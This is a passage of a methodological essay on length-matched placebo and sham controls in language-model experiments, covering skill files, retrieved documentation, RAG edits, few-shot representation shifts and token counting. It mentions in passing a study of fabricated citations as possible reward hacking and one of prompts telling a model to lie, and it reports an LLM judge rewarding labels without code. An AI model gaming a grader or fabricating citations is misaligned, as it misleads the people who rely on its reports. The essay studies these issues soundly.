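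Shuffling keeps a document's words, so a function name or key term can still give the model a hint. Other controls remove such words but keep the grammar. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026), a study of image captions, replaced each content word with another of the same part of speech, so a caption about a running black dog could become one about a jumping silver table. The software also took each caption apart and reassembled it, which might have altered the text. To check this, the experimenters put captions through the same process without replacing any words, and the results hardly changed.

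A same-domain placebo is hard to write because generic advice can help too. Jehu-Appiah (2026), in *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints*, tested a claim that banning the verb "to be" restructures a model's reasoning. One control banned filler words, which should not have had that effect, yet it improved reasoning more than the ban on "to be". Such a placebo is still informative because it shows that the gain doesn't require the proposed mechanism. But a small difference between treatment and placebo does not mean that the treatment does nothing.

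The labels-only scaffold doesn't control for length, because the headings alone are shorter than the full instructions. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) therefore pairs it with a length-matched placebo.

For the last kind of control, the experimenter reassigns real documents so that no task keeps its own, which is called a derangement. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used one to test written explanations of a model's predictions. Accuracy at judging the size of a prediction's error was 47.9% with the right explanation, 45.8% with another case's explanation and 45.0% with none, and the differences were not statistically significant. The same method works for error messages in code repair, although *Form, Not Content?* (2026) notes that its reassigned messages did not exactly match the originals in token length.

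Content from the wrong task may mislead a model as well as fail to help it. Adding a control with neutral text in the same format separates these possibilities. In *Lessons from Luck* (2026), an agent read a saved lesson before choosing between two tools. Some runs replaced the lesson with one written after the opposite outcome, and others with a true but irrelevant fact in the same format. In a positive control, the agent received an explicit instruction to use the worse tool, to check that the experiment could detect an influence if there was one.

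### Building the control in six steps

1. **Count tokens with the model's own tokenizer.** Word counts are a poor substitute, especially for code, where `x+=1` is one unbroken string but several tokens. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) matched 1,250 replacement texts exactly, but counted strings between spaces and used the same rule for every model, so the token counts could still differ. In *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness* (2026), the experimenters measured prompts with the Llama 2 tokenizer and gave them to Llama 3.1 as well, which uses a different one. It is also best to count the finished prompt, since joining two pieces of text can change how the tokenizer splits them.

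2. **Match each item, not the average.** The prompts in that experiment averaged 457 tokens in one group and 453 in the other, with standard deviations of 22 and 26. The averages are close, but the difference between two prompts drawn at random, one from each group, has a standard deviation of about 34 tokens. The experimenters relied on a non-significant t-test, which cannot establish that lengths are equal. Matching a whole prompt can also hide mismatches inside it. When *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) translated an agent's environment into Chinese, the policy documents shrank to 36% of their English length in characters and the error messages to 30%. Padding the environment back to the English prompt length changed the success rate by only 0.24 points. The experimenters did not pad each document separately, however, so they could not fully exclude length as a cause when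 they translated just one component. Selecting existing texts of equal length can be costly, and in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) it left only 20 usable examples. Writing a new control for each item avoids that loss.

3. **Keep the position and the wrapper.** The wrapper is the fixed text around the document, such as markers for its start and end. If the document comes before the problem in the user's message, the control should too. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, added irrelevant text to a numerical summary and found a large change in the model's choices. As they point out, the addition changed the length, the context and the position of the numbers together, so the result isolates none of them. *RoutePrism* (2026), a study of agents' memory, shows how to fix the position. In one test, padding before and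 after the stored material made both the total length and the starting point of the question equal across prompts.

4. **Check both documents for leaked hints.** A leaked answer in the real document inflates the content effect, and one in the control reduces it. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) describes a simple automatic check for prompts that a search procedure had written. It flagged every benchmark item that shared a capitalised word or acronym, a date, a number or a run of five words with the prompt. Only one of the twelve prompts produced no flags. A flag calls for inspection, because two texts can share a number by accident, and a paraphrased answer may escape the check altogether. For code, the search should also cover function names and the values that appear in the tests.

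5. **Confirm that nothing was cut off.** Some software silently shortens a prompt that exceeds its limit, and the longest documents then lose text, or push out part of the problem. The experimenter should compare the number of tokens sent with the number the model processed. If the design shortens documents on purpose, the matching has to come afterwards. The same check applies to answers that reach the output limit.

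6. **Record output tokens in every condition.** Equal prompts can lead to unequal amounts of reasoning, as the experiments with Shakespeare and unrelated problems showed. Sometimes the output length needs its own control. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), one prompt asked for at least two academic citations and another asked for at least three substantive paragraphs without mentioning sources. A longer answer has more room for citations, so comparing the two separates the request for sources from the request for more text. The request alone does not guarantee equal lengths, so the token counts are still necessary.

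### Office supplies as a control for data-science advice

Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, followed much of this procedure. A skill is a reusable file of instructions that goes in front of a task. Huang had a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent write one skill for each of four stages of data work, with no human editing. Each skill explained when to use it, then gave a core procedure, worked examples and reference notes.

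Nine configurations of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic attempted all 56 tasks, 14 per stage. The models dated mostly from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each received the task in a single prompt and could not run code or revise its answer. Only the extraction stage clearly tests code generation, because there the models wrote SQL queries, which a program then ran. For the other stages, automatic checks compared cleaned tables, statistics and structured reports with the expected results.

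For the control, Huang wrote coherent instructions for arranging a shared office-supply station. These instructions had the same wrapper, a similar layout and the same kinds of sections as the real skills, but no data-science content. Huang avoided random strings because they might have been an unrealistic distraction.

Every model attempted every task three times in each condition, for 10,584 runs. Huang counted a task as passed if at least two of the three attempts passed, so each condition has 504 results, one per task-model pair.

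| Text added to the task | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3% |
| Core procedure | 67.5% |
| Core procedure and worked examples | 68.5% |
| Core procedure and reference notes | 67.3% |
| Full skill | 67.5% |
| Full skill, then a sentence giving the task priority | 68.7% |
| Office-supply control | 66.9% |

None of the skills reliably improved the pass rate. The plain comparison already shows this, since the full skill scored 0.8 points below no skill, but it cannot show whether useful advice offset some harm from the longer prompt. If it had, the office-supply text should have scored well below both the full skill and no skill.

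The office-supply text scored lowest, but not by much. It scored 1.4 points below no skill (95% confidence interval −3.4 to +0.6), and the full skill beat it by 0.6 points (−2.2 to +3.4). Compared with the office-supply text, the full skill turned 26 failures into passes and 23 passes into failures (McNemar's test, p = 0.775). A large hidden benefit is therefore unlikely, but an advantage of two or three points remains possible.

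The results by stage are less uniform. The token counts here come from OpenAI's `o200k_base` tokenizer.

| Stage | Skill tokens | Control tokens | No skill | Full skill | Office supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | 725 | 721 | 57.1% | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| Data extraction | 910 | 902 | 88.9% | 91.3% | 89.7% |
| Statistical analysis | 1,094 | 1,090 | 29.4% | 28.6% | 27.8% |
| Reporting | 947 | 942 | 97.6% | 99.2% | 97.6% |

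Data preparation had the largest drop. Huang suggests that general rules in the skills conflicted with specific instructions in the tasks. In one case, the task was to fill missing ages with the median, but the reference notes recommended copying the previous value forward, and the model followed the notes. Such conflicts evidently caused some failures. But while the full skill led to eight fewer passes than no skill out of 126 task-model pairs in this stage, the office-supply control text, which had no rules about missing values, still led to six fewer. Most of the average loss could therefore have come from having any long set of instructions in the prompt.

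The sentence giving the task priority raised data preparation only from 50.8% to 51.6%. Across all stages, it recovered 12 of the 23 task-model pairs that had passed without a skill and failed with the full skill. It also introduced eight new failures and lost four passes that only the full skill had achieved.

The control and the skill match in length to within 1% under both tokenizers Huang used. In data preparation, the control is four tokens shorter than the skill under `o200k_base` and six tokens longer under `cl100k_base`. Both tokenizers are OpenAI's, but six of the nine configurations used models from Google or Anthropic. The match is probably close for those models too, but Huang did not measure it.

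Output length is a larger gap in the matching. With reasoning modes off, the full skill raised the median answer length from 432 to 783 tokens for Anthropic's models and from 337 to 353 for OpenAI's. Huang gives no corresponding figures for the office-supply text, so it is unclear whether the two conditions led to equally long answers. The shorter versions of the skill had no matched controls, and deleting the worked examples removes both their content and their length, so comparisons among those versions are harder to interpret.

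The benchmark may also have been unable to detect a benefit. Without a skill, 28 of the 56 tasks had pass rates above 80% and 11 had pass rates below 30%, which left 17 between those levels, where a change is easiest to see. Huang did not include an expert-written skill for these tasks. If one had raised the scores, it would have shown that the benchmark could detect a useful skill, and the null result for the generated skills would be stronger.

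### Subtracting random text from internal representations

Researchers also use length controls when they measure what happens inside a model. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) studied few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples before a question. The examples usually help but sometimes lower accuracy, possibly because they distort the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that encodes the text at a given point. But the few-shot prompts were five to eight times as long as the plain ones, and length alone can also change a representation.

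Ovcharov measured the change as one minus the cosine of the angle between two representations, taken at the point where the model gives its answer. The result is zero if they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. A second measurement replaced the examples with random text of the same length, and the difference between the two gave the "content delta":

$$\text{content delta} = \text{shift}_{\text{examples}} - \text{shift}_{\text{random text}}$$

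For Llama 3.3 70B, the examples caused a shift of 0.319 and random text caused a shift of 0.252, so the content delta is 0.067. The length share is 0.252 divided by 0.319, or 79%. The paper says this share ranges from 40% to 79% in some places and from 14% to 79% in others, but neither range matches its table. The lowest share is about 11%, for Qwen3 32B (0.017 out of 0.157). The share is below 40% in nine of the 12 models, and the median is about 22%. Length accounted for more than half of the shift only in Llama and DeepSeek R1 14B.

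Ovcharov's main finding is that models with a larger content delta gained more from examples. On news classification, the rank correlation between the two was 0.65, while the reported correlation between the gain and the uncorrected shift was 0.20. Both correlations are positive, although Ovcharov describes the contrast as a reversal. The table's figures give a rank correlation of about 0.41 for the uncorrected shift, so the difference is smaller when both correlations are calculated the same way. These calculations use ten models because DeepSeek R1 and Falcon Mamba gave invalid answers. On the other task, predicting the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases, the correlation between content delta and gain was 0.59 (p = 0.074).

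The subtraction assumes that the total shift is the sum of a part due to length and a part due to content. Angles in a high-dimensional space do not generally combine this way. Suppose random text turns a representation by 30 degrees, a shift of 0.134, and the content of the examples turns it by another 30 degrees. If both turns are in the same direction, the total shift is 0.5 and the content delta is 0.366. If the second turn is at right angles to the first, the content delta is only 0.116. If the second turn exactly undoes the first, the total shift is zero and the content delta is −0.134, even though the content turns the representation equally far in all three cases.

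The pass rate with a real document minus the rate with its control is a valid estimate of the effect of replacing the control with the document, even if the effects of length and content are not additive. An experimenter who attributes 60% of a gain to length and 40% to content is assuming that they are.

Random text also differs from real examples in grammar and word frequencies, as Ovcharov acknowledges, so the part attributed to length includes the effect of reading nonsense. Shuffled examples, or real examples with wrong labels, would separate these effects more finely. To test whether the examples harmed Llama, Ovcharov masked them. Accuracy rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, but that is only two more correct answers out of 204 than the 58.3% scored without examples. The model was also a compressed 4-bit version, which may behave differently from the original.

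Two other experiments support the narrower point that length affects such measurements. *Rift* (2026) compared a model's internal states after honest prompts and after longer prompts that told it to lie. Padding the honest prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens raised the measure from 0.160 to 0.179, closing about a quarter of the gap to the lying prompts' 0.238. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), a simulation that varied only the length of online comments reproduced 78% of an apparent difference in how the similarity of comments changed over time.

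None of these studies measured whether generated code was correct. Ovcharov's two tasks required a model to choose among seven categories, and no one has tested whether content delta predicts anything about writing programs.

### Sham text for plans and retrieved documents

In other experiments, a "sham" is a control text that stands in for a plan or a retrieved document. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested agents that handled simulated customer requests such as returns and changes to orders. Some agents received a plan written for the task, while others received shuffled words from the shop's policy, with the same word count and wrapper as the plan.

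Over 265 matched runs, the real plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points compared with the sham text. The 90% confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 13.36, and the lower end of the more usual 95% interval would be near zero. The gains came mainly from the more complex tasks, and one model, Kimi, gained almost nothing.

Plans can also outperform a sham because the sham does harm. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a condition with no added text, which the sham beat by 1.89 points. That gives no sign of harm, so the plans' advantage probably came from something useful in them, but the comparison does not identify what. A coherent plan differs from shuffled words in grammar as well as advice, and a plan written for a specific task may contain part of its solution. Using another task's plan as the control would match grammar and layout more closely, and inspecting the plans could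 reveal leaked steps. The sham's length was also matched in words instead of tokens.

Wenzhang Du's *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) matched lengths more closely. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model retrieved documents along with a question. Du took questions that a small model, Qwen3-4B, had answered wrongly and either added missing evidence or deleted passages that did not support the answer. The additions lengthened the prompt by about 57 tokens on average, and the deletions shortened it by about 451.

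The sham for an addition added the same number of passages from other questions, which an automatic check had found not to support the answer. For a deletion, Du replaced the unhelpful passages with other text of the same token length in the same positions. The matched prompts differed in length by less than 0.2 tokens on average. Adding real evidence repaired 22.3 percentage points more of the failures than adding the sham did, with a 95% interval from 18.1 to 26.7. With length matched, removing the unhelpful passages had an effect of 10.1 points, with an interval from 7.7 to 12.6.

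Du's design needs a sham to control for more than length. The model had initially answered every question wrong, so an edit to the prompt could only correct an answer or leave it wrong. Even a meaningless edit can correct some wrong answers, and without a sham those corrections would count as evidence that the added documents helped. The same applies to a code-repair experiment that starts only from programs that failed their tests.

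## Do instructions and retrieved code help because of what they say?

Huang's data-science skills produced no gain to explain. When a prompt does raise the pass rate, the cause may be its advice, its headings, its length or an instruction about the form of the answer. Similarly, a code-retrieval method that puts more text in the prompt may outperform others because of the added length rather than the content of the code.

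### A coding skill modelled on Popper

In June 2026, İşcan tested a skill based on the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories should be judged by whether they survive serious attempts to refute them. The skill tells a model to break its program into named claims, design tests that would expose each claim if it were false, rate each test's severity from 0 to 1, and revise the program before answering. It also forbids final verdicts such as "verified" and "looks good".

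The skill served as the system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's request. İşcan compared it with three alternatives on HumanEval+, which is HumanEval with a larger test suite, and published the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data.

| Condition | System prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6, one answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | No skill | 95.1% | 34.8% |
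| Labels-only | The skill's headings and output requirements, without the procedure | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Full | The whole skill | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Placebo | General programming advice of similar length | 96.9% | 54.3% |

Best of eight is pass@8 with exactly eight answers per problem, so it measures whether the model can produce a passing answer in eight attempts, not whether a user without the tests would pick that answer.

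Sonnet was predicted to score at least five points higher with the full skill than with the vanilla prompt. But it failed only eight of the 163 problems with the vanilla prompt, so even a perfect score would have been a gain of 4.9 points. The four conditions met the study's criterion for equivalence, which required every difference to lie within five points, but they had little room to differ. In an earlier pilot on seven problems, the skill had led by 14 points, a difference of one problem. Sonnet also ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which may add its own instructions, so the vanilla condition may not have been a bare prompt.

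Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, had far more room to improve. With the full skill, it solved 43 problems that it had failed with the vanilla prompt, and failed seven that it had solved. This gain of 22 points is very unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.0000002). İşcan had to avoid one way of running the model because it silently cut prompts at 2,048 tokens. The full skill has about 4,874 tokens, and İşcan says the cut would have turned the full condition into the vanilla one.

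### What each comparison identifies

The 22-point difference between labels-only and vanilla is the combined effect of the headings and output requirements. Full adds the text under the headings, which includes the procedure, the severity formula, and the demand to revise, and also makes the prompt longer. Together, these additions change the score by zero points.

The placebo controls for the extra length, which could otherwise hide a benefit. The full skill scored 2.4 points higher than the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.3 to +9.2. A large hidden benefit is therefore unlikely, but a benefit of five points remains possible. The interval for the difference between the full skill and the labels-only version is −6.1 to +6.1, slightly too wide to establish equivalence within five points. It is also uncertain how closely the placebo matches the skill in length, because İşcan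 had not yet tabulated the token counts.

Qwen scored 19.5 points higher with the placebo, which gave general programming advice, than with the vanilla prompt. Comparing the Popper prompt with the placebo therefore shows only that Popper's ideas had no clear advantage over ordinary advice. Off-topic instructions, such as Huang's text about office supplies, would have shown whether Qwen needed programming advice at all. The labels-only result does show that the gain did not require a long prompt.

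The full and labels-only conditions each solved 93 of the 164 problems, but each solved 12 that the other did not. Some of this disagreement would appear even between two runs of the same prompt, since seven of the eight answers involved random sampling. We can't tell how much because no condition was repeated.

The experiment also couldn't test the most practical part of the skill, which tells the model to run its tests with tools and not to grade itself, because Qwen could only write text. İşcan suggests that a skill that generates and runs real counterexamples might do better, and this result isn't evidence against that.

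### Better programs or better-formed answers?

İşcan attributes Qwen's gain to the structure of the prompt, but the single-answer scores suggest a more specific explanation. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token, Qwen solved 5.5% of the problems with the vanilla prompt and 37.2% with the full skill. There are no single-answer scores for labels-only or the placebo.

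A vanilla score of 5.5% with one answer is hard to reconcile with 34.8% for the best of eight. If the model has a chance $p_i$ of solving problem $i$ with one answer, the expected best-of-eight score over $N$ problems is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^8\right]$$

For a given average chance of solving a problem, the best-of-eight score is highest when every problem has the same chance. An average of 5.5% therefore allows a score of at most 1 − 0.945⁸, or about 36%, and Qwen came close to that limit. Taken at face value, this means that Qwen was almost equally likely to solve easy and hard problems. The results with the full skill were more typical. Qwen's answers passed 24.9% of the time on average, which would allow a best-of-eight score of up to 90%, but the actual score was 56.7% because Qwen solved some problems often and others never.

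Badly formed answers could explain the vanilla scores. The grading software looks for a block of code, extracts the requested function from it and fails the answer if it finds none. If Qwen usually left out the code block or changed the function's name, it would fail easy and hard problems alike, and only an occasional well-formed answer could pass. The calculation also assumes that the 5.5% is typical of all eight answers, but the seven random ones may have been better. That difference would be odd too, because with the full skill the temperature-zero answer did better than the average of the eight.

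Unlike the vanilla prompt, the labels-only prompt contains what İşcan calls an output contract. If that contract led Qwen to format its code so that the software could read it, part of the 22-point gain came from fixing the format. That would be useful to anyone running the model, but it would not show that Qwen had become better at programming.

İşcan does not compare the 5.5% with the HumanEval+ score that Qwen's developers published for this model. A published score far above 5.5% would suggest that the vanilla setup was losing programs the model can write, but it would not show where the fault was, because developers use their own prompts and extraction software. Sorting the failures into syntax errors, extraction failures, wrong function names and failed tests would be more direct, and İşcan lists this as future work. Another test would be a prompt with one sentence about the required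 format and no headings. If that also raised the best-of-eight score to about 57%, the other headings would be unnecessary.

### A judge that gave points for labels

Developers often evaluate skills by asking another language model to score the output against a rubric. İşcan also built a check for this method, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge and scored outputs for three hand-written cases from 0 to 20. For this check, İşcan tested the skill in stages, with two intermediate versions that the HumanEval+ experiment did not include.

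| Version of the skill | Mean judge score |
|---|---|
| Vanilla | 4.6 |
| Labels-only | 9.1 |
| Labels and a numbered procedure | 13.2 |
| The same with a severity formula | 14.0 |
| Full | 14.4 |

İşcan then gave the judge an artificial output that contained the severity labels but no code or procedure. It received 10 of the 20 points for substance, more than the average real output received under the vanilla or labels-only condition. The scores above are therefore weaker evidence than usual that each part of the skill adds something.

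The judge's scores were also very consistent when repeated, with an agreement of 0.959, where 1 is perfect. But a judge can be consistent and still reward the same irrelevant feature every time. Agreement between three different judge models was only 0.544.

The full skill thus beat labels-only by 5.3 points on the rubric but had no advantage when tests decided the result. Some of the 5.3 points may be real, since the two results come from different tasks and a rubric may legitimately reward qualities that tests ignore, such as a clear explanation. But İşcan had decided in advance that the artificial output, which contained no code, should earn no more than 70% of the average score of real outputs from the matching version, and it earned 71%. That is only just over the limit, but giving half marks to an output with no program to evaluate would be a problem under any threshold.

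Qwen did no better when it rated its own answers. İşcan had it rate the eight answers it had written with the full skill and kept the highest-rated one, which passed 25.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for an answer drawn at random. Always taking the temperature-zero answer would have given 37.2%. In 60% of cases, Qwen chose the answer in the same position on the list. This may be a bias towards that position, but the order of the answers never changed, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of position from that of content.

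### Skill studies without matched lengths

Most comparisons of skills have no placebo. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) ran three agents on 486 office tasks, once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries, for 5,832 runs in total. The agents answered questions about US Treasury documents or edited spreadsheets. The libraries turned 553 failures into passes and 324 passes into failures. The libraries differed in size and wording, and Tank and Nama state that they did not match them for length.

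The design can still show whether installing a particular library helps a particular agent, which is nearly all a team needs to know when deciding whether to install it. For Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the pass rate on spreadsheets rose from 70.2% to between 81.1% and 82.1% with each of three libraries. Only these three of the 18 comparisons showed gains that remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

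The gain may come from hints about particular tasks rather than from general advice, because an automatic process wrote the skills after analysing the agents' failures on these same benchmarks. Testing the skills on tasks that were not used to write them would reveal this, but comparing them with a length-matched placebo would not.

The 324 losses are harder to interpret because each agent attempted each task only once per condition. Suppose an agent passes a task half the time whether or not it has skills. In a quarter of such comparisons, it will pass without them and fail with them by chance. The three libraries also share one baseline run, so a single lucky pass there can produce three apparent losses. A second run without skills would have shown how many results change even when the prompt stays the same.

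Codex with GPT-5.4-mini opened a skill file on at most 1% of the spreadsheet tasks. Yet with each library it solved 28 to 30 tasks that it had failed without skills, and failed 23 to 27 that it had solved. Tank and Nama attribute some of these changes to the short skill descriptions, which stay in the prompt even if the agent never opens a skill. Their clearest example is a question about customs duties. Sonnet correctly answered about 37.7% without skills, but about 38.8% with each of the three libraries, even though it opened no skill. Two of the descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs", which may have led it to the wrong figure. Getting the same wrong answer with all three libraries is better evidence for this explanation than a single changed result, but most of the changes lack such support.

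Tank and Nama recommend a condition with the descriptions alone. Adding a condition with descriptions of unrelated skills, matched in length, would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of having any list of skills in the prompt.

Their results also have a grading problem like the one that may affect Qwen's vanilla score. The software that checked the spreadsheets could not calculate some Excel functions and marked correct formulas as failures. Of the 663 outputs with formulas that were marked as failures, 226 were correct. Correcting the grades raised Codex's pass rates from about 67% to 78% or 79%. The published correction covers only the runs with skills, so the new figures cannot be compared with the uncorrected baseline.

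In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) found much larger gains. They used 30 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies expert-written skills for tasks in 11 fields, including software engineering. Two models attempted each task five times under each of six conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. The conditions were no skill, the original skill, and four rewritten versions of it.

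| Condition | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| Original skill | 67.3% | 50.7% |
| General principles | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Procedure without an example | 61.3% | 44.0% |
| Procedure with one example | 62.0% | 45.3% |
| Detailed checklist | 58.7% | 45.3% |

All five versions scored far higher than no skill. There was no placebo, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain depends on the experts' knowledge. A large gain doesn't prove that the knowledge mattered, because general advice raised Qwen's score by 19.5 points. However, GPT-5.5 is much less likely than a half-billion-parameter model to need help with answer format, so knowledge written for the task is the more plausible explanation. It would also explain why these skills helped and Huang's automatically written ones did not.

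The four rewrites are a different kind of partial control. Each drew on the same summary of the original skill's content, so similar results suggest that the style of presentation matters less than having the content. Adding an example changed the pass rate by only 0.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.3 for DeepSeek. The checklist was 0.7 points better than the general principles for GPT-5.5 and 6.7 points worse for DeepSeek, and both confidence intervals include zero. Xu and Wu calculate that with 30 tasks they could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 16 points. They also did not hold token length constant, so the comparison between the checklist and the general principles varies both length and level of detail.

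### Retrieved documentation at equal token cost

Documentation can supply facts that a model doesn't know, such as the exact name of a function. Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) studied this in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, using pandapower, a Python library for simulating electricity grids. Each of the 2,000 tasks in their benchmark requires a program that calculates a single number. Without documentation, even the best open model they tested wrote programs that ran to completion on fewer than a third of the tasks. In a sample of 100 failures, nearly half came from using functions or attributes that don't exist.

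Their method predicts which functions a request needs. It combines this prediction with the model's results on an earlier quiz about the library, and adds short pieces of documentation on what the model seems not to know. The paper compares it with keyword retrieval, which looks for documents that share words with the request, and dense retrieval, which converts texts to lists of numbers and looks for similar lists. The table gives averages over ten open models for the first attempt at each task.

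| Text added to the request | Prompt tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 182 | 5.8% |
| Function names only | 248 | 9.0% |
| Selected documentation | 1,451 | 36.7% |
| All documentation on the predicted functions | 3,513 | 38.1% |
| Keyword retrieval | 4,189 | 11.0% |
| Dense retrieval | about 3,700 | 12.1% |

Dense retrieval used more than twice as many tokens as the selective method, so its low score might reflect harm from a longer prompt rather than worse documentation. To test this, Wu and colleagues lowered dense retrieval's limit until its prompts averaged 1,429 to 1,474 tokens, depending on the model, compared with 1,415 to 1,504 for the selective method. Accuracy fell further on seven of the ten models. Since shortening the prompts did not close the gap, the selective method's lead must come from the content of its text rather than the amount.

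The rerun also shows why the tokens have to be measured. Both methods originally had a nominal limit of 2,000 tokens, but one produced prompts of about 1,450 tokens and the other about 3,700.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the selective method chooses better documentation. The matched comparison supports the slightly broader claim that the method provides better context, because it also included short notes on result tables that dense retrieval did not have. Some of its lead may come from these notes. Giving both methods the same pool of notes would isolate the effect of selection.

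A further control tested the most distinctive part of the method, the quiz about what each model knows. Wu and colleagues replaced each model's quiz results with a constant, as if the model knew nothing, and kept everything else the same. The replacement changed the prompt's length on 33% to 64% of the items, so it did alter the input. Average accuracy never differed by more than 1.2 points, and every confidence interval included zero. As with the Popperian skill, the full method helped, but the component it is named after made no detectable difference.

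The names-only condition is the nearest equivalent to İşcan's labels-only prompt, and names alone were not enough here. They raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's score from 1.6% to 15.6% but lowered Llama-3.1-405B's from 13.5% to 4.2%. HumanEval-style problems require little beyond ordinary Python, whereas a pandapower program also needs the right parameters and result columns, which the names do not supply.

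The advantage of selection did not carry over to new libraries. On 90 tasks each for OpenDSS and PyPSA, two other power-system libraries, three models generally did at least as well with dense retrieval as with the selective method. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reached 15.6% on OpenDSS with the selective method and 66.7% with dense retrieval. The selective method used about a tenth as many documentation tokens, so this comparison again could not separate the effect of the documentation's content from the effect of its length. When the prompt budgets were equal, two of the six comparisons still favoured dense retrieval and the other four were inconclusive.

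The quiz appears to have caused part of the problem. Qwen correctly recalled 72 of 76 OpenDSS function paths when asked about them one at a time, so the method gave it little documentation on names. But when Qwen wrote complete programs for control devices, 17 of 18 failed because they called members that do not exist, compared with six under dense retrieval.

A program could produce a correct number without performing the requested analysis. Using automatic checks and review by engineers, Wu and colleagues estimated that 81.5% of the accepted outputs from open models came from programs that had performed it. The other programs used the wrong network, skipped a modification or read the wrong column.

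### When the limit removes the evidence

A token limit can also remove the text under test. *VITAL-RAG* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) examined 16,490 code-completion tasks for which the benchmark identifies the code needed from another file. The retrieval system included that code among its five selected items for 64.16% of the tasks, but after the software fitted the selection into 4,096 tokens, the complete code remained for only 39.59%.

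For many tasks, the model never received all of the relevant code, so an experimenter who took the first figure as the share of prompts containing that code might mistake a weak result for a failure to use it. Lu and colleagues raised the second figure to 63.67% with 35.63% fewer tokens by treating several excerpts from the same function as one item and limiting the space for each item. These percentages describe the text that reaches the model and do not show how many more programs would work.

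### Twelve excerpts from five files or from twelve

Some systems limit the number of excerpts instead of the number of tokens. Adkins and Trapaidze (2026), in *The Recall Trap*, tested what happens when such a system spreads its excerpts over more files. They used 500 software issues from SWE-bench Verified and gave the model 12 excerpts from the repository. The model had to write a complete repair in one answer, without tools or access to other files.

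The two conditions differed only in whether the system was limited to one excerpt per file. With the limit, the 12 excerpts came from about 12 files rather than about five, and the system found the right file in 87.8% of prompts, compared with 80.6% without it. Developers commonly use measures like this to tune retrieval.

Yet the models resolved fewer issues with the wider selection. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 39.2% of the issues with one excerpt per file and 46.8% without that restriction. It resolved 73 issues only without the restriction and 35 only with it (McNemar's test, p = 0.0003). Removing the restriction raised Qwen3.6-27B's rate from 9.2% to 12.8%, with 33 issues gained and 15 lost.

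The twelve excerpts averaged 1,525 tokens without the restriction and 1,451 with it, a difference of about 5%. Adkins and Trapaidze therefore looked separately at the 179 issues where the unrestricted prompt was shorter, since extra tokens cannot explain an advantage there. GPT-5.6 Sol still gained 23 issues and lost 9, a net gain of 7.8 points, close to the overall 7.6. Qwen gained 18 and lost 4.

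These 179 issues are not a random sample, and the excerpts still differ in more than length. Trimming every pair of prompts to exactly equal length would be a stricter control. But a further experiment also suggests that length is not the explanation. When each excerpt came from a different file, Qwen3.6-27B resolved 43 of 499 issues with four excerpts and 44 with 40. Without that restriction, the number rose from 67 to 90.

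The setting changes the number of files, the number of excerpts per file and the ranking of the excerpts at once. The restriction may lower the success rate by keeping the wrong excerpt from each file, such as a function's first line instead of its body. Adkins and Trapaidze tested this with Qwen3-Coder-30B by keeping the same 12 files and replacing each excerpt with another chosen at random from the same file. The success rate fell from 6.6% to 3.0%, while the unrestricted selection reached 12.4%. The retrieval system therefore chose excerpts within each file better than chance, and poor choices there do not explain the restriction's lower success rate.

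The gain more likely comes from including more of the right file. Without the restriction, the prompts contained on average 17.9% of the lines that the developers' repair changed, compared with 9.0% with it. In 60 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 73 gains, the right file was present under both settings. The unrestricted prompts also contained fewer unrelated files, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing more of the right code from that of seeing less of the wrong code.

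The answer format could also have contributed. The model had to quote the existing code exactly before replacing it, which is easier when the prompt contains more of that code. In a later run with complete records, Adkins and Trapaidze considered only the repairs that the software could apply. Of these, 53.1% passed the tests without the restriction and 47.9% with it. The two groups contain somewhat different issues, but the remaining gap suggests that easier quoting doesn't fully explain the effect.

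The result depends on the retrieval system. With keyword retrieval, removing the restriction lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 37.2% to 34.0%. It also added much less of the relevant code: the share of changed lines in the prompt rose only from 5.9% to 8.8%. On the Python tasks of another benchmark, SWE-PolyBench, the same model showed no benefit, with six gains and seven losses. The setting also made no detectable difference for an agent using Claude Sonnet 5, presumably because the agent could open any file and read what the excerpts had left out. It resolved 65.9% of the issues with the restriction and 64.5% without it.

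## Does showing a model its errors beat giving it more attempts?

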